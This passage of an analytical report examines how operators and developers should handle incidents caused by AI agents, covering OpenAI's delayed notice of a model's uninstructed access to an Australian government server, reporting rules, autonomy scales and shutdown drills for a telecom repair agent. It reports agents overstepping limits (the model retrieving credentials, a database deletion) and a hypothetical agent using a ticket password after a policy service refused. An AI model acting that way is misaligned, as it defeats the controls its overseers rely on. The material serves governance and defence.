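Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the act. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the act, and at least another 29 before it wrote to the agency. If a 24-hour reporting rule had applied to the company from 12 August, the warning would have arrived on 13 August, four weeks earlier. That would still have been 56 days after the act, because a reporting deadline doesn't start until somebody reads the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the same rule would have brought the warning forward by a day at most. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and gone to the FBI, but it did not know whose agent was responsible.

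None of the three laws would clearly have required the developer to warn the victim, even if they had applied in both countries. NIS2 and CIRCIA require infrastructure companies to report incidents in their own services to the authorities. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the market, but OpenAI was running an experimental model it never meant to release. The same gap could affect the regional operator, for example if a company on another continent ran an agent that found a forgotten password for one of the operator's routers.

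OpenAI sent the email at 02:42 on 10 September to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public, and staff read it at 14:12 the next day, during the inbox's daily check. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident as low in impact, and told the Australian Signals Directorate that afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for the agency, acknowledged that it could manage the inbox better. A 24-hour duty to report is of little use if the recipient checks its inbox once a day, so an infrastructure operator needs an address for such warnings that alerts the duty engineer at any hour.

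In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. By then, Services Australia had already passed the earlier version to its minister. This is a good reason to report incidents in stages, with a short warning first and corrections later, and for victims to check their own logs instead of relying on the developer's review.

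OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that the company should have responded better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The company's framework for reporting misaligned models, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". OpenAI gives security as the reason, since a public notice can reveal an unrepaired weakness. That justifies delaying publication but not a private warning to the victim, who needs the information to fix the weakness.

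### The October practices and their definition

Ten days after that hearing, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but states that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. According to National Law Review, the practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs that record refused actions, notifying every party whose system the agent compromised, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' own investigators. In August, OpenAI sent Services Australia only an email to a public inbox, which fell short of these practices.

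A "control incident" is one in which the AI system is the source, unlike a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The action must be uninstructed, and a footnote excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The closed port is harder to classify, but the Medicare access qualifies because OpenAI had asked the model to research public statistics, not to run commands on a government server.

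| Cause of the closed port | Control incident? | Incident under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer planted the false sentence to steer the agent | No, because an attacker directed the action | Yes |
| The network map was out of date | Probably not, because the agent kept to its task and the engineer approved | Yes |
| The new model checks links less carefully | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes |
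| The policy service refused, and the agent used a password from a ticket instead | Yes | Yes, if service suffered |

The exclusion makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know how often its models break limits by themselves, because counting attackers' successes would make the figure less clear. It is unhelpful for deciding when to report, because the operator would have to investigate the cause before it knew which procedure applied. In all four cases, the operator should first stop the agent's changes, preserve the records and inform those affected, and classify the incident later.

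Parnes objects that the practices barely cover the companies that deploy agents and the organisations that agents harm. This is largely fair. The practices mention victims mainly as people a developer should notify, and offer them little help with what to do next, such as how to recognise another company's agent in their logs. But the practices are still useful to deployers. The regional operator could apply most of the advice on permissions, shutdown and evidence unchanged.

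The practices also leave open who should check a developer's account of its own incident. They recommend using independent outside auditors and involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics object to OpenAI and Anthropic relying on a few little-known non-profit groups, such as METR, instead of established incident response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder but have less experience judging why a model acted as it did, so investigating a serious incident probably requires both kinds of organization.

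### NIST's plan for its general guide

The older American guide to incident response, SP 800-61, applies to every organisation, including deployers. On 2 November 2026 NIST announced IR 8621, an internal report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It may also revise SP 800-92, its log management guide.

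If no attacker was involved, the closed port would belong in Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to writing. The plan has no deadlines, and earlier versions took a long time. The guide appeared in 2004 and was revised in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Operators can add such terms now. The regional operator's contract could require the software firm to report any known fault in the agent within 12 hours, and to obtain the same promise from the laboratory, so that a fault the laboratory discovered would reach the operator within 24 hours. The laboratory should also keep old model versions for at least as long as the operator keeps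 its encrypted copies of the model's input, because an investigator needs both to reproduce what the agent did on the night of the outage.

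## How much autonomy should be allowed, and for which tasks?

An operator can set its agent's autonomy separately for each task. The regional operator's agent could restart the customer login service without human approval and still have no control over the chillers. The main test should be whether something outside the agent limits the harm a wrong command can do. Urgency and a good track record also matter, but neither makes up for the lack of such a limit.

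### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy scales measure different things, so an agent can rank high on one and low on another. IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, separates an agent's action-space (the systems and commands it can reach) from its autonomy (how freely it chooses among them). Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just checks afterwards.

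*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) classifies agents by who controls the program. At the lowest of the five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which tools are available, and the model decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it.

TM Forum, a telecom industry association, rates network autonomy from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 4, the system monitors the network, analyses problems, decides what to do and acts, while people still help to set the goals. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) stresses that Level 4 applies to "select scenarios", such as fault management in the radio network, not to a whole network.

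| Scale | Where the repair agent falls |
|---|---|
| IMDA | An engineer approves its port changes and only checks its route changes afterwards |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five levels, because it chooses among fixed tools and writes no code |
| TM Forum | Roughly Level 4 for moving traffic within limits, lower for port changes |

An operator that advertises "Level 4" has therefore told its customers little until it names the job.

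### Four positions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, still gave this advice when it was last modified on 10 September. The argument for the limit is that waiting does little harm compared with a serious mistake. An operator that keeps its agent away from the DNS servers for another year loses some savings, while one bad restart could affect every customer. Operators can also follow the rule without predicting what the agent will do. Its weakness is that it has no clear end, because the agencies want caution until security practices, tests and standards mature but do not say how to judge when they have.

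The same guidance also supports widening autonomy in stages. Operators start with limited access, extend it as they learn how the agent behaves, and take it back after failures. Each stage gives operators evidence for the next, but they learn nothing about harder tasks if they never move beyond low-risk ones. IMDA takes this approach too. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, presented the first version of the framework in January, and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

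Singapore's GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, took this approach with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two agents to use on systems outside critical infrastructure, without connections to external tool servers. During this phase it built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved servers. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

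Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that stay under some human control and object only to fully autonomous ones, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can get around safeguards by opening a route that nobody foresaw, and steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

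This argument comes from a review of products and earlier research, not from a count of accidents. The claim of no clear benefit is also too strong, because the same paper finds that assistance and efficiency can grow with autonomy. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could offset human error, which the Optus outage shows is a substantial problem. The paper also defines full autonomy inconsistently. Its list of levels puts every agent that writes and runs code at the top, even one that works only on a test copy of the network, while its written definition covers only agents that go beyond set constraints. The written definition is more useful to an operator because the constraints protect the network.

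Telecom operators argue for autonomy because it speeds up repairs. Their equipment can raise more alarms in a day than control room staff can read, and customers stay cut off until someone deals with the fault. About 55 percent of autonomy assessments concern fault management, according to Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, so the repair agent is of the most common type. China Mobile claims that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut average repair times by 30 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Telkomsel reported a 6 percent improvement in a trial of AI-driven operations in eastern Indonesia.

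The operators reported these figures themselves, and the gap between them suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the network and the starting point. Independent evidence on autonomy levels is also weak. TM Forum considers its own scoring tool too subjective. It puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, whereas a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79 percent at Level 0 or 1.

The systems with validated scores also do narrower jobs than the argument for speed suggests. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* reports that the first formal Level 4 validation went to the Danish operator TDC Net for saving energy in its radio network. In June 2026, Australia's NBN Co earned one for managing a weather effect that bends radio signals. Its system finds the cause, applies a fix and can undo that fix automatically, but it works without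 people only in the "standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News also cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the person who reviews exceptions.

### Do low-risk tasks stay low-risk?

The agencies' advice works only if an operator can tell which tasks are low-risk. Before Dayos, a company that sells automation software, let an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the agent now handles 60 percent of requests alone, such as password resets and access requests. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and does not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to live systems and to permissions.

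The categories overlap, however, because granting an access request changes somebody's permissions. A password reset is also less reversible than it looks, because IT staff can reset the password again but cannot take back what an impostor read in the meantime. Dayos audits only a sample of the automatic actions, so an impostor could go unnoticed for days.

A harmless task can also become dangerous without any change to the agent. Suppose the regional operator lets its agent close duplicate tickets, so that 50 reports of one fault become a single ticket. Months later, the monitoring team builds an alarm that goes off when more than 30 open tickets mention failed emergency calls. When 50 customers next report failed emergency calls, the agent closes 49 of the tickets and the alarm does not go off. At Optus, customers' complaints were the early warning that never reached the engineers. Here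 the agent would remove the same kind of warning while doing its job correctly.

Operators may not even know which agents they have. TechInformed reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security vendor Token Security, in which 82 percent of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65 percent had experienced an incident involving an agent within a year. The figures do not show whether supposedly low-risk tasks caused the incidents, but a company cannot check what has come to depend on an agent it does not know about.

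The agencies are therefore right to worry about connections, but a list of low-risk tasks is not enough protection. The operator has to rate the risk of each task together with the systems that use its results, and repeat the rating whenever a new system starts using them. The drug company MSD takes a simpler precaution with agents built into software it buys. By default, it lets those agents act only inside their own product, because the vendors may not have tested every action across products.

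### Does a good record predict rare failures?

Widening autonomy in stages assumes that an agent's record at one stage helps predict its performance at the next. China Mobile ran its system in two provinces for more than a year before starting to extend it nationally, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. In Hangzhou, engineers used the system to close more than 8,000 fault tickets a month. If a year's 96,000 tickets included no serious outage, the rule of thumb for failure-free trials would support a failure rate below 1 in 32,000. The same record over the roughly 7,300 changes the regional operator's agent makes each year would support only a rate below 1 in 2,400. Operators of large networks can therefore learn about rarer failures than operators of small ones.

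But China Mobile's engineers closed those tickets with the system's help, so the record reflects their work as well as the system's. The same problem arises when the regional operator considers letting its agent do something that currently needs approval. Suppose the duty engineer has approved 388 port changes without an outage and correctly rejected 12. The log of completed changes shows no outages, yet the agent was wrong in 3 percent of its 400 requests. Once she stops reviewing them, mistakes like those 12 will reach the network. The operator should therefore judge the agent by all its requests, including the rejected ones.

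An agent's track record mostly covers ordinary conditions. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to the company's technology chief, John Saw. People could not have made them in time. But the number does not show how many adjustments helped, and a storm is when an agent acts most often, in conditions it has seldom met. AWS's DNS automation had a long record of routine updates before it caused the October 2025 outage.

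An agent's good record is much better evidence about frequent mistakes than about rare ones. It can justify more autonomy where the worst result is slow service in one town for an evening. Where the worst result is a region without emergency calls, the operator needs a limit on the agent that works even if the record is misleading.

### Do attackers' agents change the balance?

Defenders argue that people cannot respond in time to attackers who use AI agents. The cases so far are mixed. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, long enough for people to step in, while the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Faster attacks also make a powerful agent a more valuable target, because an intruder who takes it over gains its permissions and speed.

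A fast response helps only if it prevents more disruption than its false alarms cause. Suppose the agent may cut a router off from the network whenever it suspects an intruder, and it does so 100 times a year. If two of those alarms are real, the other 98 each leave 4,000 customers without service for a quarter of an hour, a total of 98,000 customer-hours. In a successful attack that took down DNS for all 200,000 customers for three hours, they would lose 600,000 customer-hours. The agent would have to prevent one such attack about every six years to make up for the false alarms, and the operator has no records from which to judge whether it would.

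The operator could let the agent freeze the router's settings instead. The router would refuse all new commands but keep carrying traffic, so a false alarm would not disrupt customers' service, and the duty engineer could lift the freeze with her emergency login. A freeze would not stop a flood of traffic or undo changes the intruder has already made to the settings, but it would give her time to investigate. Attackers' use of AI strengthens the case for fast defences that do little harm when triggered by mistake, but it is a poor reason to give an agent broad control of the network.

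### Eight tasks of the repair agent

The agencies want operators to rate impact, likelihood and reversibility. For a repair agent, the time available also matters, because even a safe decision can leave people without service if it comes too late. In the table, "advise" means the agent makes suggestions and a person or another system acts. "Act within limits" means the policy service checks each command and no person approves it.

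| Task | Harm from a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Time available | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a customer login server | Low: some customers cannot open their accounts | Within minutes | Hours | Act within limits | The other servers keep running |
| Move a town's traffic to its second link | Medium: 4,000 households get slower service | Within seconds | Minutes | Act within limits | A program checks spare capacity, and the router restores the old route if a test call fails |
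| Freeze a router's settings during a suspected attack | Low: repairs on that router wait | Within seconds | Seconds | Act within limits | Customers' traffic keeps flowing |
| Switch off a port | High: emergency calls may fail | The port yes, the missed calls no | Minutes | Act after approval | Safety depends on whether the other link works |
| Restart a DNS server | High: all customers may lose service | Usually within minutes | Minutes | Act after approval | The harm is not confined to one area |
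| Choose which area comes back first | High: a hospital may wait too long | No | Minutes | Advise | The agent estimates repair times, and a conventional program sets the order |
| Stop a chiller | High: heat may ruin equipment or injure someone | Not once the hall has overheated | 14 minutes at most | Advise | An engineer decides, and the controller starts a spare by itself |
| Write a new script and run it on the routers | Unknown until it runs | Unknown | Hours | Not permitted | The policy service can check only the kinds of command it knows |

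A short deadline alone does not justify giving the agent more autonomy. The chiller case leaves little time to act, but the harm is severe, and checking the agent's command cannot show that the other chiller is actually cooling the hall. A conventional controller with its own meter is faster and easier to test than the agent. For DNS, the operator's standing exception for a total failure already covers the urgent case.

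The decisions in the table depart from the agencies' advice in at least one row. Moving 4,000 households and a clinic to another link is not a low-risk task, so the operator has to justify letting its agent do it by showing that the agent does better than a script or a second engineer. Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies only to the last row. An engineer can still use a script the agent drafted once she has read it and run it on a spare router. The table leaves out changes to the core routers, which still need approval from two engineers.

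### When to widen autonomy and when to withdraw it

A pilot that is too small gives the operator little evidence. The agent repairs about 20 faults a night across 300 edge routers. In a pilot with ten routers, it would repair about two faults every three nights, and the operator would need 450 nights to collect the 300 repairs that would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. With 100 routers, this would take 45 nights. The operator can choose those 100 from routers that carry no emergency calls or industrial links, so that the larger pilot does not put more lives at risk.

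Switching off a port is the obvious candidate for wider autonomy. The agent needs approval now because the engineer has to judge whether the other link works, but a program could check that itself. The operator could let the agent switch off ports without her on these conditions:

- The policy service reads the other link's traffic counters directly and refuses the command if the link is down or nearly full.
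- Staff have tried to make the agent switch off the wrong port, and the policy service has refused every time.
- Someone has checked all the agent's past requests, including those the engineer rejected, and they came from the model version now in use.
- Enough engineers are on call to take the task back the same night.
- A named manager signs the decision, which lapses after six months unless she renews it.

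The operator should extend the agent's autonomy in only one way at a time. If it adds port changes and another 100 routers in the same week, and outages then increase, it cannot easily tell which decision caused the increase.

Autonomy should be quicker to withdraw than to grant. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which events trigger a review, including model updates, changes in the business, abnormal behaviour and new legal requirements. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want some restrictions to take effect automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The rules for the repair agent could look like this.

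| Event | What the agent loses at once | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|
| It tries a password or command outside its job | Every right to make changes | After investigators explain the attempt and engineers close the gap |
| One of its changes blocks emergency calls, however briefly | That type of change on every router | After engineers add a new limit and repeat the pilot |
| The laboratory replaces the model | Every right to make changes | After a replay of past faults and a week of suggestions only |
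| The test call or automatic rollback stops working | Route and port changes | After staff confirm that both work |
| Another system starts to rely on its work | The task concerned | After someone has rated the task again |

One serious event is enough to trigger these rules, because an operator that waits for a statistically convincing rise in failures has to let those failures happen.

A shortage of engineers needs a different response. If several resign in the same month, the operator is less able to repair faults by hand, so switching the agent off would lengthen every outage. The operator should stop extending the agent's autonomy, and should hire or train staff before it takes any task from the agent that the remaining engineers could not do themselves.

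### Switching the agent off

The agent may have several repairs under way when the duty engineer decides to stop it, so the operator needs a procedure for taking over those repairs.

1. She presses the stop button, which blocks the agent's commands and reverses unconfirmed router changes. The service that issues the agent's certificates also stops renewing them.
2. The policy service lists the jobs that the agent had started, so she does not have to rely on the agent's own summary.
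3. A program copies the agent's notes, settings, model version and logs for the investigators.
4. Scripts take over the most common repairs. A script can move traffic to a second link under the same capacity check, although it cannot work out why the first link failed.
5. The engineer repairs the faults that have cut people off, starting with any that block emergency calls. Faults that only slow the service wait until the morning.

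This works only if there are enough engineers. In 2023, China Mobile's experts in Guangdong province spent an average of 45 minutes on each fault in one part of the network. At that pace, the regional operator's 20 faults a night would take 15 hours, and one engineer could finish about ten in an eight-hour shift. The operator therefore needs a second engineer on call or scripts that can handle about half of the faults.

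A large operator would find it harder to return to manual work. Guangdong had 30,000 such faults a month, which took 22,500 hours of expert work, enough to occupy about 150 people full-time. China Mobile estimates that automation has reduced its labour needs by the equivalent of 5,500 people a year, about a tenth of the workforce in the areas concerned. If those people have left or moved to other work, the company cannot call them back at short notice when it has to switch the system off. IMDA points out that agents also take over the simple jobs that new employees learn from, which adds to the loss of manual skills.

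The regional operator can test how well its staff manage without the agent by switching it off without warning on one ordinary night each month. It should record how long the first manual repair takes and how many faults are still open in the morning. Once a year, the drill should also shut off the policy service and the network map, since a major outage could disable both along with the agent.
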